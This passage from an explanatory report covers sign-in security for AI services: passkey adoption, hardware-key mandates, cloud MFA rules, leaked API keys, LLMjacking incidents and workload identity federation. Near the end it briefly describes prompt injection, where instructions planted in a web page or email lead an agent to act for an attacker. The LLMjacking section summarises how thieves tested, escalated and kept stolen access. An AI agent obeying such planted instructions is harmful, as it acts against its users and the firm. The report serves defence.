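Because of the last gap, device-bound sessions work mainly against thieves who copy a session and use it elsewhere. They still remove much of the value of stolen cookies to buyers. NIST requires services to keep the usual limits on session length even for device-bound sessions. Asking for the passkey again before risky actions doesn't fully close the gap either, since malware could wait for the engineer to approve one.

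### Are synced passkeys enough for high-risk access?

OpenAI has decided that software passkeys are not enough for its most advanced cyber models. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, accounts in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme have had to sign in with hardware passkeys since 1 September 2026. Users must turn on a setting that permanently disables account recovery by text and email, and must register a hardware security key and a second passkey, which may be software. If OpenAI also accepted the software passkey for the cyber models, a thief could attack that one instead.

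Forrester, a research firm, objects that hardware keys cost money to ship and replace, may be hard to get in some countries, and can be awkward for people with limited dexterity or vision. It also points out that attackers can still steal a session after a hardware sign-in unless the user repeats the sign-in for every request, which would prevent programs from running unattended. Any service that keeps users signed in has this problem, though Forrester calls it unique to OpenAI's case.

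Forrester's alternative is a "device-bound, software-only" passkey with a secure way to sync it, plus continuous checks on how the account is used. But a passkey that syncs is no longer bound to one device. If Forrester means synced passkeys, its argument is that they stop relay phishing just as well and that more people can use them. Forrester would reserve even synced passkeys for high-risk security models.

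The argument for hardware keys is that software can't copy the private key. NIST's list of threats to synced passkeys includes a break-in at the sync service, theft through the cloud account's recovery process and unauthorised sharing. The list doesn't include how often these happen, and Forrester offers no figures either, so neither side has shown how many break-ins hardware would prevent.

Both hardware keys and synced passkeys have commercial backers. Yubico sells security keys and offers OpenAI's users a special price, so it has a financial interest in its claims for hardware. 1Password and Dashlane, the password managers that Forrester suggests, sell syncing. The W3C standard supports both synced and device-bound passkeys, and its editors include employees of Yubico and of Apple and Google, which run sync services.

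For a restricted model, hardware keys seem the better choice. A developer with a few corporate customers can afford them, and an attacker who wants that model has good reason to spend weeks on one engineer's cloud account. Hardware keys seem a worse fit for a consumer chat service, because customers who lost their only key would flood its recovery desk. The choice matters less if the developer's help desk will reset an account after a phone call, since an attacker could then bypass either kind of passkey.

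## Can strong sign-in be required of everyone?

A chat service with hundreds of millions of users can't send each of them a security key, as the developer of a restricted model can, so it needs a sign-in method that works on devices most users already own and lets them in quickly and on most attempts. The company must be able to pay for the equipment and for the staff who help people with problems. Few honest customers should lose their accounts for good, because that can hurt them as much as having the account stolen.

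### What optional protection allowed at Snowflake

Snowflake runs online databases for other companies. In spring 2024, thieves signed in to its customers' accounts with passwords that malware had copied from employees' and contractors' computers, in some cases years earlier. Google's security firm Mandiant found no sign that the thieves had broken into Snowflake itself. Mandiant and Snowflake told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. The thieves took data about customers of Ticketmaster and the bank Santander, and records of whom nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers called and texted during about six months of 2022.

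The Snowflake accounts the thieves entered had no multi-factor authentication (MFA). Snowflake offered it, but each user had to turn it on, and administrators had no simple way to require it of everyone in their company. A code from an app or even a text message would probably have stopped a thief who had only an old password. In July 2024, Snowflake gave administrators a simple way to require MFA, and in October it made MFA the default for people in newly created accounts.

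An employee who skipped MFA at one of these companies saved a few seconds a day, but the people whose records the thieves took had no say in that choice. The case for compulsory MFA is much stronger for someone who manages a company's databases or rented computers than for a chat subscriber, because skipping it puts other people at risk. A subscriber who declines MFA mostly risks their own conversations.

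### What the cloud companies require

The three largest cloud companies have all moved from recommending MFA to requiring it, though their rules cover different users. The Google Cloud dates are those it announced in November 2024.

| | Amazon Web Services | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use MFA | The root user, the original login that can do anything in an account | People who sign in to manage Azure resources | People who sign in to manage Google Cloud resources |
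| Start | 2024 for main and standalone accounts, spring 2025 for other accounts in an organisation | October 2024 for web portals, October 2025 for changes made with command-line and similar tools | Early 2025 for people with passwords, end of 2025 for those who sign in through their employer's system |
| Permitted methods | Passkeys, security keys and code generators, but not texted codes | Any method the customer's administrator allows, including texted codes | Google's usual second steps, including texted codes |
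| Outside the rule | Other users in the account, and programs | Programs with their own identities, and people who only use an app hosted on Azure | Programs with their own identities, and people who only use an app hosted on Google Cloud |

Amazon's rule leaves the widest gap among human users. Firms are supposed to keep the root login for rare tasks and give engineers separate logins for daily work, but Amazon lets each firm decide whether to require MFA on the separate logins. Microsoft requires MFA on engineers' daily logins but accepts texted codes, which a phisher can relay. It let customers with complicated systems apply for more time, but did not exempt the emergency accounts that firms keep for when normal sign-in fails. It advised firms to protect those accounts with passkeys or certificates.

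Amazon said that more than 750,000 root users turned on MFA between April and October 2024, and Microsoft said that its rule for the Azure portal had reached all customers by March 2025. Both rollouts show that a large provider can require MFA of business customers without driving them away, but the companies' statements don't measure how many break-ins the rules prevented. Requiring MFA is also easier with business customers because they have administrators who can help a colleague with a lost phone.

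### How many people use passkeys

The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated in May that 5 billion passkeys were in use, though one person may have a dozen. According to Lakshmanan (2026), more than a billion WhatsApp users have passkeys.

FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, in which 75% said they had enabled a passkey on at least one account and 49% said they used passkeys regularly when they could. The interviews took place online, with adults who regularly sign in to websites or apps, so they missed many of the people who would struggle most with a compulsory passkey. The report also puts the share of organisations adopting passkeys for staff at 68%, but this includes pilots and covers only organisations with at least 500 employees.

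People who know about passkeys don't always use them. In a survey by Yubico and Okta, 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still used a password to sign in to work (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*).

Companies' own sign-in records are better evidence than surveys. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) uses figures that the alliance and the research firm Liminal collected from nine alliance members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TikTok. The 2026 edition covers 15 consumer services, according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds*.

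| Average across the companies that reported | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that could have a passkey | 93% | 90% |
| Accounts that had one | 36% | 38% |
| Sign-ins that used one | 26% | 36% |
| Passkey sign-ins that succeeded | 93% | 93% |
| Other sign-ins that succeeded | 63% | 78% |

The two columns describe different groups of companies, so the changes between them don't measure progress reliably. The 2025 edition anonymised its results, and the alliance exists to promote passkeys.

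Dashlane, which makes a password manager, reports that passkeys accounted for 28% of its users' sign-ins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay (Muncaster, 2026, *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*). The share was 23% at the coding site GitHub (McConvey, 2026, *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability*). Only 57% of Dashlane's users had a passkey, although people who install a password manager probably care more about security than most. But they may use passkeys less than they could because Dashlane fills in their passwords.

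McConvey reports that services get the best uptake when they make passkeys the default, and Diego Zavala of the FIDO Alliance draws the same conclusion from the 2026 index. In December 2026, the alliance announced that more than 120 companies and services in Japan offered passkeys, over twice as many as a year earlier. Brokers there were interested in passkeys as a defence against phishing (ケータイ Watch's *「パスキー」導入企業・サービスが120を突破、フィッシング詐欺抑止に証券会社から注目* (2026)). The investment service WealthNavi went further and announced that it would require all customers to use a passkey for withdrawals through its app, in stages from October (FinWave Japan's *ウェルスナビ、アプリ出金時のパスキー認証を10月以降必須化 全機能で設定完了へ* (2026)).

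### Success, speed and support

At the success rates in the 2026 index, a service that handles 100 million sign-in attempts a day would have 7 million failures if everyone used passkeys and 22 million if everyone used other methods. A mandate would prevent fewer than those 15 million failures, because the people who have passkeys today mostly chose to set them up, on devices that support them, and the remaining customers would probably fail more often. Google's users in 2018 failed security-key challenges more often than texted codes, but they had to find a separate key, whereas a synced passkey is already on the phone.

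Passkeys also save time. The companies in the 2025 index reported an average of 8.5 seconds for a passkey sign-in and 31.2 seconds for traditional MFA. In 2026, nine companies reported that passkeys were 2.8 times faster and saved 27 seconds, which implies roughly 15 seconds compared with 42.

The FIDO Alliance reported in 2025 that sign-in problems reaching help desks fell by "up to" 81%, but that is the best company's result and may be far from typical. Four companies in the 2026 index reported annual savings on texted codes ranging from about $1 million to hundreds of millions of dollars. All eight companies in the index that measured phishing reported fewer successful attacks after they introduced passkeys, though the index doesn't separate the effect of passkeys from that of other defences.

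### OpenAI's strict setting and the risk of lockout

Most services in these figures still let customers fall back on a password or a texted code. OpenAI offers a setting that removes those fallbacks for personal ChatGPT accounts and for Codex, its coding tool. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, 30 April 2026) presents the setting as an option for journalists, officials, dissidents, researchers and anyone else who wants stronger protection.

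An owner who turns it on can sign in only with a passkey or a security key. OpenAI disables the password, sign-in codes, and recovery by email or text. Its support staff can't restore access by resetting the password or adding a new sign-in method. Sessions end sooner, and the owner gets an email alert at each sign-in. These changes block thieves who trick someone into typing a password into a fake page, take over the victim's phone number, or phone support with a convincing story. Someone who steals an open session can still use it, though for less time.

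To enrol, the owner must register at least two passkeys or security keys, one of which must work across devices, and save a set of recovery keys (OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*). Each recovery key works once. The account stays locked for 48 hours after someone enters one, so a thief who finds a printed key can't use the account immediately. An owner who suspects that someone else has the recovery keys can replace them, which cancels the old set.

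An owner who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently. Under OpenAI's ordinary MFA, such an owner can contact support, pass a verification process that may take a few days, and receive a single emailed sign-in (OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)*). OpenAI allows this only once per account. The process helps honest owners regain access, but a thief who controls the mailbox could try to exploit it.

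Whether the strict setting is worth it for a given person depends on four quantities:

D × T > P × L

D is how much the setting reduces the yearly chance of a takeover, and T is the harm a takeover would do. P is how much the setting raises the yearly chance of a permanent lockout, and L is the harm such a lockout would do.

No published figures give P for ChatGPT, so this example uses invented ones. In a given year, an owner has a 5% chance of losing each of two sign-in methods and a 10% chance of being unable to find the recovery keys. If these events are independent, the chance of a permanent lockout is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10, or one in 4,000. Microsoft's 2022 estimate for work accounts with MFA implies roughly one break-in a year for every 6,300 accounts. If a lockout and a takeover are equally harmful, the average person who already uses ordinary MFA would be slightly worse off with the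 strict setting, even if it stopped every takeover. A dissident with a 1% chance of a takeover each year would be far better off, since that risk is 40 times the risk of lockout.

Across a billion users, the same assumptions give 250,000 permanent lockouts a year. The true number could be higher, because a stolen bag may contain a laptop, a phone and a key together, or lower, because a synced passkey survives the loss of a device. The calculation supports OpenAI's decision to make the setting optional for the public. Someone with only a password can get most of the benefit by adding a synced passkey and removing the password, while keeping a slower way to recover the account.

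Since 1 June 2026, OpenAI has required the setting for individuals who use its most capable cyber models, who now also need a hardware key. Organisations can instead confirm that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

Owners can turn the setting off, which brings back passwords, texted codes and email recovery, although Forrester describes the loss of email and text recovery as permanent. OpenAI says it "may" ask for a passkey or security key before allowing this. If it did not ask every time, a thief with an open session could turn the setting off and then attack a weaker method.

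### What two keys per person would cost

In late 2026, Yubico's *YubiKey 5 NFC* page listed a widely used security key at $58, with 6% off orders of 200 or more. At the discounted price, a key and a spare cost $109 per person. A basic key that supports only passkey-type sign-in cost $27.65 in the spring (Staples' *Yubico Security Key C NFC Two Factor USB-C Authentication Key*). OpenAI's customers could buy a pair of YubiKeys for $68, down from $126 (Yubico's *YubiKey*). The table leaves out delivery, tax and support.

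| | 1,000 staff | 100,000 developers | A billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two YubiKey 5 NFC keys | $109,000 | $10.9 million | $109 billion |
| The pair offered to OpenAI's customers | $68,000 | $6.8 million | $68 billion |
| Two basic keys | $55,000 | $5.5 million | $55 billion |

If people lost 5% of the more expensive keys each year, replacing them would cost a company with 1,000 staff about $5,500 a year, which is trivial compared with their salaries. For 100,000 developers, replacements would cost about $545,000 a year, on top of the initial $10.9 million. A large AI company could afford that, but it would also have to deliver keys to people in many countries and help those whose keys failed. It could reduce the cost by requiring hardware keys only from developers who manage a firm's account or use a restricted model, and accepting synced passkeys from the rest.

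The last column mainly shows that hardware keys for everyone are out of the question, because no company would buy 2 billion of them at these prices. Synced passkeys cost almost nothing per additional user, because they run on phones and computers that people already own. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* lists the lack of physical tokens to hand out as one of the main advantages of passkeys in large deployments.

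### People a mandate would leave out

If 90% of accounts can have a passkey, a service with a billion accounts still has 100 million that can't. Many belong to people with old phones. Passkeys need at least Android 9 or iOS 16, and some people with older phones can't afford to replace them.

On a shared phone, a synced passkey relies on the phone's lock to tell one person from another, so anyone who knows the family PIN can sign in to every account on the phone. A woman whose partner insists on knowing her PIN may keep her conversations more private with a memorised password than with a passkey. People using a library computer can sign in by scanning a QR code with their own phone, but only if they have one that supports passkeys.

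Disabled people who find hardware keys hard to use may manage better with a synced passkey. Most phones and laptops accept a PIN instead of a face or fingerprint scan, which helps people whose bodies the sensors don't recognise. A service that wants to include blind users has to test its own sign-in pages with screen readers, because the browser and the device control only part of the process.

Hardware security keys are hard to buy in much of the world. OpenAI first offered its pair of keys in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. The offer later expanded to ten more countries, including Egypt, Japan and Mexico, for a total of 42 (Jadhav, 2026, *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries*). India, Brazil and Nigeria are not included. Customers outside the 42 countries can use any compatible key or a software passkey.

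People switching between iPhone and Android phones used to risk leaving their passkeys behind. The messaging service LINE, which began to support passkeys in November 2026, says that users with compatible phones can copy them between Apple's and Google's password managers before they switch (ASCII.jp's *LINE、パスワードを忘れても機種変更できるように パスキー対応を順次開始*). Copying doesn't help someone whose phone breaks first, unless they still have the cloud account that synced their passkeys.

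A service can protect most customers without excluding the rest if it grants exceptions account by account. It could require passkeys from customers whose devices support them and let the others use an app code. If it offered the app code on every account instead, a phisher could exploit it against any customer. WealthNavi's rule suggests another compromise, requiring the stronger proof only before a risky action. A chat service could let people ask questions after an ordinary sign-in and require a passkey before they export their whole history or change their recovery details.

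### What the main AI services offer today

None of the main chat assistants requires ordinary customers to use a passkey. The table's details for Gemini and Copilot are based on the Google and Microsoft accounts their users sign in with.

| Service | Usual way to sign in | Second factor | Strictest option for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Password, or an account with another company | Optional: app code, phone prompt, code by text or WhatsApp, or passkey | Advanced Account Security |
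| Claude | Google account or emailed link | None of its own | A well-protected Google account or mailbox |
| Gemini | Google account | Google's second steps, including passkeys | Google's Advanced Protection Program, which requires a passkey or security key |
| Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft account | Microsoft's second steps, including passkeys | Passkey, with the password removed |

When a customer has set up several sign-in methods, ChatGPT shows the most secure one first, but the customer, or a phisher relaying the sign-in, can choose any of them.

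Claude users can't set a password, so they have none to reuse or leak. They sign in with a Google account or a link sent by email, according to Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account*. Assodigitale's *Claude senza autenticazione a due fattori* (2026) points out that Claude therefore depends on the protection of the mailbox, while ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity both offer MFA. If the engineer's mailbox requires a passkey, a thief can't easily open it to collect the link. But when someone opens the link on a different device from the one that requested it, Anthropic shows a code to type on the first device, and a fake site could ask for that code.

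Developers sign in to Anthropic's console with the same two options (Anthropic's *Log in to your Console account*). A thief could do more damage there, because developers use the console to create API keys. OpenAI offers MFA on its developer platform but doesn't let administrators require it across an organisation. Unless its staff sign in through a company system that enforces its own rules, a firm that builds products on OpenAI's models must rely on each developer to turn on MFA, as Snowflake's customers did in 2024.

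## How should programs and AI agents prove who they are?

A firm that requires every developer to use a security key must still protect its API keys. Suppose the engineer signs in to an AI company's console, passes every check, and creates an API key for a program that summarises customers' emails. The program sends the key with every request, and the AI company uses it to identify which account to bill. The program runs at night, when nobody is there to touch a security key, so the AI company asks for no further proof of identity.

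A thief who copies the string can send requests from any computer and never sees a sign-in page. MFA protected the console when the engineer created the key, but it doesn't apply when someone uses the key. The thief can keep using the key until the firm cancels it, even if the engineer changes their password.

### How keys leak

Programmers often write a key directly into a program's code and later publish the code with the key still in it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 28.65 million new secrets of this kind in code uploaded publicly to GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%, while public uploads grew by 43%. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, so it benefits from large totals, and many of the secrets it finds may no longer work.

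AI tools have created a new place for keys to leak. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software, and popular set-up guides tell users to put their keys in a settings file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 worked. It also found secrets in 3.2% of uploads written with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 1.5% of all uploads. GitGuardian blames the people who accept the code more than the tool, and the gap could also reflect larger uploads or newer projects.

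Security professionals make this mistake too. In May 2026, Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had been exposing credentials for several highly privileged government cloud accounts in a public GitHub project.

Attackers can steal keys that nobody has published by planting code in the packages that programmers use to build software. In a 2025 campaign called Shai-Hulud, such code stole secrets from the computers that installed the packages. GitGuardian's analysis of the second wave found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 computers. Each secret appeared about nine times on average, so deleting one copy would rarely have removed it. About 59% of the computers were machines that build and test software automatically.

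Attackers also steal credentials from servers with unpatched flaws, and some servers run AI models without requiring a key. The security company Pillar set up decoy AI servers that required no key. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reported 35,000 attack sessions against them between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day.

Owners are slow to cancel leaked keys. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

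### LLMjacking

LLMjacking means using stolen cloud credentials or API keys to run AI models at the victim's expense. The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024. In *LLMjacking*, Brucato (2024) described thieves who took cloud credentials from a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a common framework for building websites, and then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's Amazon account.

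The thieves had a script that could test credentials for ten AI services. On Amazon's service, they deliberately sent invalid requests, because the type of error shows whether an account can use a model. They also checked whether the account recorded its prompts. Amazon's standard log records the failed requests, so a firm can set an alert for them.

Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that passes many people's requests through a pool of accounts without revealing the credentials. This suggested the thieves meant to sell access. The proxy's developers say it won't use an Amazon key if the owner logs prompts, so turning on prompt logging may deter some thieves as well as help with an investigation.

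Brucato estimated the most a thief could cost a victim in a day. Amazon then let an account process up to 500,000 tokens (word fragments) a minute with Claude 2, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand, and Brucato assumed that the thief would reach this limit in four regions:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

This is a security vendor's worst-case estimate, not a customer's actual bill. Sysdig later raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus, according to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate*. By then, attackers had begun turning on models the victim had never enabled, and Sysdig had recorded over 85,000 requests on a single day in July 2024.

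Within two years, criminals had divided the work. Cohen and Fogel traced one operation in which bots searched the internet for unprotected AI servers, a second set of machines tested those servers, and a website resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Morin (2026) points out in the Sysdig article *LLMjacking* that buyers no longer need any technical skill.

*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a May 2026 case from the August report of the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker had a long-term access key to a corporate cloud account, but the account initially blocked the AI models. To get around this block, the attacker used the key to obtain temporary credentials, gave the account more permissions, and completed the remaining requirements in the cloud company's console.

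The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's limits slowed the traffic. The requests varied in length, model and region, and CrowdStrike thinks many came from the attacker's own customers. CrowdStrike's report doesn't include the final bill. It also describes "cost harvesting", in which an attacker runs up the bill mainly to hurt the victim.

The largest reported losses are from several LLMjacking incidents that Google and its security firm Mandiant responded to in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) describes charges of more than $100,000 in a day at some organisations, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access. Google sells cloud security too, but these figures are charges from incidents it investigated, so they are better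 evidence than Sysdig's calculation.

In one of these cases, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that the thief was supplying a resale service that charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes the service could profit only by using stolen keys. Other resellers undercut the official price by pooling free credits, so a low price alone is weak evidence, but Google had also seen stolen keys going into this service.

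Google's investigators saw thieves use several methods to find and keep access:

- One group collected keys from public GitHub projects and tested them with requests too small to trigger the owners' alerts.
- A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 ran a fake sign-up page that tricked visitors into pasting in an active access token, which made their passwords and MFA irrelevant.
- The same group used stolen keys to try to create more keys, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.
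- Another attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived program accounts to escape limits on how fast each one could send requests.
- Some attackers left extra accounts behind, one of them disguised as a tool for reducing bills.

Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group said he had seen only a handful of such incidents at the start of 2026. He also said criminals pay little for an individual's AI account but much more for a company's, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Google found that the average price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled during the year.

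### Workload identity federation

A firm can avoid storing a key by using workload identity federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a token that soon expires. This works because the platform running the program can already identify it. For example, when GitHub runs a firm's tests on GitHub's own machines, it can identify the project and the version of the code. It can put those details in a short statement and sign it with a private key, much as a device signs a passkey reply.

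An administrator at the engineer's firm first gives the AI company a rule. The rule names the platform to trust, the details that its statement must contain, and the service account that the program may act as. A service account is an identity for a program, with no password or email address to steal. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example in which only the main version of one GitHub project qualifies. If the engineer's nightly program followed that example, it would sign in like this:

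1. When the program starts, GitHub gives it a signed statement that names the issuer (GitHub), the intended recipient (the AI company), the project and the version of the code.
2. The program sends the statement to the AI company and says which service account it wants to use.
3. The AI company checks the signature with GitHub's public key and compares the statement with the rule. If the request comes from another project or an unapproved version, it refuses.
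4. The AI company returns an access token, which the program sends with each request instead of an API key.
5. Before the token expires, the program repeats the exchange with a current statement.

Anthropic made workload identity federation generally available on 17 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a firm can set a token to last from one minute to 24 hours, and the default is one hour. A token also can't last more than twice the time left on the identity statement exchanged for it, unless that would be less than a minute. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) says that the company's logs record every exchange and request against the service account. When several programs share an API key, a firm can't easily tell which one sent a request.

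The rule can also limit what the program may do. OpenAI lets a firm give the token fewer permissions than the service account has, and never lets such a token manage the firm's whole organisation. Anthropic lets federated programs manage an organisation if the firm grants that right. By default, Anthropic's token has the same access as an API key for one workspace (a section of the firm's account), so a firm that accepts the default gets a shorter-lived credential but not narrower rights.

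Federation has several weaknesses:

- Anyone who can change the approved version of the code can put their own program there, and GitHub will sign for it. Anthropic says the method is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the statement.
- A broad rule can admit the wrong program. OpenAI accepts patterns that match every project in a firm, so a careless administrator could let in an abandoned test project.
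- An old key may remain in use. Anthropic's software uses a stored API key ahead of federation if it finds one, so the firm must remove the key everywhere and then cancel it. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, does the reverse and prefers federation.
- A thief who copies the token can use it until it expires, and malware that stays on the machine can copy the next one as well.
- Some set-ups still store a secret somewhere else. In WSO2's *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a guide from an identity software company, the agent uses a stored secret to get its signed statement.

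Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends federation for programs on cloud platforms and automatic build systems, but suggests API keys for prototypes and work on a developer's own computer. People working interactively can sign in with a command instead. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, offers federation only on its business plans, according to its *Workload identity federation*.

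### What a shorter life saves

A firm that keeps using API keys can replace them regularly, which is called key rotation. If a thief copies a key at a random moment, it will on average have half its life left, so the average loss is:

loss = r × R / 2

Here r is the cost of the theft per hour and R is the number of hours between replacements. At Sysdig's 2024 ceiling of $46,080 a day, r is $1,920. A stolen key that is replaced weekly would stay valid for another 3.5 days on average, and the theft would cost $161,280. With a one-hour token, those figures would fall to 30 minutes and $960.

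The table repeats the calculation with Google's figures for 2026. The last column uses the case of nearly $1 million in under eight hours, or about $125,000 an hour.

| Life of the key or token | Average time left | At $46,080 a day | At $100,000 a day | At $125,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.5 days | $161,280 | $350,000 | $10.5 million |
| One day | 12 hours | $23,040 | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
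| One hour | 30 minutes | $960 | $2,083 | $62,500 |
| One minute | 30 seconds | $16 | $35 | $1,042 |

These figures assume that the thief starts at once, runs at full speed and goes unnoticed. The $10.5 million is ten times the largest total that Google reports, probably because victims notice such spending long before the week ends. The ratio between the rows is more reliable than the amounts, because at any given rate a thief can spend 168 times as much with a key that lasts a week as with a token that lasts an hour.

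Thieves also need time to find a leaked credential. If that takes d hours, the average loss falls to:

loss = r × (R − d)² / 2R

This applies when d is shorter than R. If the search takes longer than the credential lasts, the thief gets nothing. Cohen and Fogel found that the resale operation tested exposed servers 2 to 8 hours after public scans found them, and Morin says that attackers test anything exposed to the internet "often within hours". At Sysdig's rate, a 2-hour delay would reduce the average loss on a weekly key only from $161,000 to $157,000, and an 8-hour delay would reduce it to $146,000. A one-hour token would have expired before either delay ended.

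Neither source measured how quickly thieves find keys in published code, and automated searches might find them much faster. Malware can send a token to the thief within seconds, so d is close to zero and the figures in the table apply. The same malware could steal the replacement key or token, in which case the firm would lose more than the table shows.

### Rotation, caps, address limits and scanning compared

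| Measure | What it limits | How a thief gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Key rotation | How long a stolen key works | Steals the next key from the same place |
| Spending cap | The size of the bill | Uses up the allowance, or raises the cap from a stolen console session |
| Address limit | Where the key works | Sends requests from inside the firm's network |
| Leak scanning | How long a leak goes unnoticed | Takes keys from places the scanner doesn't see |
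| Workload identity federation | Which programs get a token, and for how long | Takes over an approved program |

Rotation depends on someone replacing the secrets. GitGuardian found that most of the secrets from 2022 still worked in 2026, which suggests that many firms don't replace them. Federation replaces credentials automatically, which may matter as much as their shorter life.

**Spending caps** give more protection than rotation for very little work. If the email program normally costs $200 a day, a $400 cap would cut what a thief could spend each day at Sysdig's rate by more than 99%. The cap should cover the whole organisation, because Google saw an attacker create new accounts to get around per-account limits. If a thief uses up the allowance, the firm's own programs stop too. A cap also doesn't control what the thief asks the model to do, and for a restricted model, a few harmful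 requests may matter more than the bill.

**Address limits** make the AI company refuse a key unless the request comes from the firm's network addresses. They stop someone who found the key on GitHub, but not malware on one of the firm's machines. They are also hard to apply to programs on rented computers whose addresses change or are shared with other customers.

**Leak scanning** can stop a key from being published. GitHub blocks uploads that contain keys it recognises, but keys from newer AI companies are more likely to slip through, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sent 2.5 million free email alerts about leaked secrets in 2025, but owners must still cancel the keys themselves. About 28% of the incidents it handles start outside code storage, in places such as workplace chat and support tickets, which a scanner of public code can't read.

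Monitoring helps with all of these. A single request from a thief looks normal, so the signs to watch for are sudden growth in use, unfamiliar models or regions, and activity at odd hours. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a network of hijacked computers made millions of calls with leaked credentials in about 24 hours before the victim cut them off. A cap or an automatic block could have stopped the calls sooner than a person checking the bill the next day.

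### AI agents acting for a person

An AI agent is a program in which a model decides which steps to take, such as reading files, running code or buying something. Like any program, it can use federation to prove where it is running. But an agent usually acts for someone too, and the services it uses need to know who that is and what that person has allowed.

The easiest way to set up an agent is to give it an engineer's password, open session or API key. The service then can't tell the agent's actions from the engineer's, and the agent can do everything the engineer can. If the agent misbehaves, the firm has to cancel the engineer's access to stop it. An agent with its own identity can have fewer rights, leave its own records and lose its access separately. OpenAI's federation for Codex, still in beta, lets a firm run the agent under either a person's ChatGPT account or a service account.

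Giving an agent its own identity creates a new problem if the service checks only the agent. Suppose a firm's agent can read every customer's file, and one customer asks it for another's records. The file service sees an approved program and hands them over. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. In *Anthropic Just Killed the API Key*, a developer's blog post, Molleti warns that federation invites such mistakes because it proves which program is calling but not which user it is working for. To prevent them, the service must identify both the agent and the user, and allow only what both are permitted to do. Engineers at Amazon's cloud business and several security companies have drafted a proposed internet standard for identifying agents.

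The security company HYPR sells AgentPass, which puts a gateway between a firm's agents and its tools. An agent starts with no permissions and can gain only those its human supervisor's role allows. The gateway keeps the real passwords and keys, and gives the agent a short-lived token for one tool at a time. Before a sensitive step, it asks the supervisor to approve with a passkey. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* reports that AgentPass can find coding agents on employees' computers, but can block their traffic only on macOS. On Windows it mainly reports what they do.

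The identity company Proof has a protocol called x401 for agents that deal with outside businesses. A website can refuse an agent's request until it receives evidence that a real person agreed to it. The agent shows the user the proposed action, and the user approves it with a biometric. A key held in hardware then signs a record linking the person's verified identity to the terms they approved, and the website can check that record itself. Users can now connect x401 to ChatGPT through its app directory. Biometric Update gives no figures on how many firms use x401 or how many bad actions it has stopped.

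Both designs fit principles that NIST has proposed for agents, which Biometric Update lists as separate identities, limited permissions and human oversight of sensitive operations.

Human approval works best when requests are rare. An engineer who has to approve every file an agent opens will soon approve without reading. Attackers exploited the same habit to beat the old tap-to-approve prompts. A passkey can prove that the engineer was present and approved a request, but not that they understood it. A firm could ask for approval only before an agent spends money, deletes data, sends information outside the firm or creates a new key.

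Limited permissions also matter when nobody has stolen a token. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them (prompt injection). The agent is running in the right place with a genuine token, so every authentication check succeeds. If the token allows the agent only to read one project's code, the attacker can't use it to empty the customer database.

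## When should AI and cloud companies check who the customer is?

Strong sign-in doesn't stop owners from misusing their own accounts. Someone who wants a model's help to break into a hospital's network can sign in with a security key. If the AI company closes the account, the person can open another under a new name.

With identity proofing, the company can ban the person as well as the account, limit each person to one account, and give investigators a name if someone misuses the model. It can also decide who may use a model with fewer safeguards. But an identity check doesn't reveal what the customer intends. A criminal with a genuine passport and no record will pass, so the company still has to watch how customers use the model.

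A verified account also needs a strong sign-in because it is more useful to a thief, who gets the access its owner earned.

### How document, selfie and business checks work

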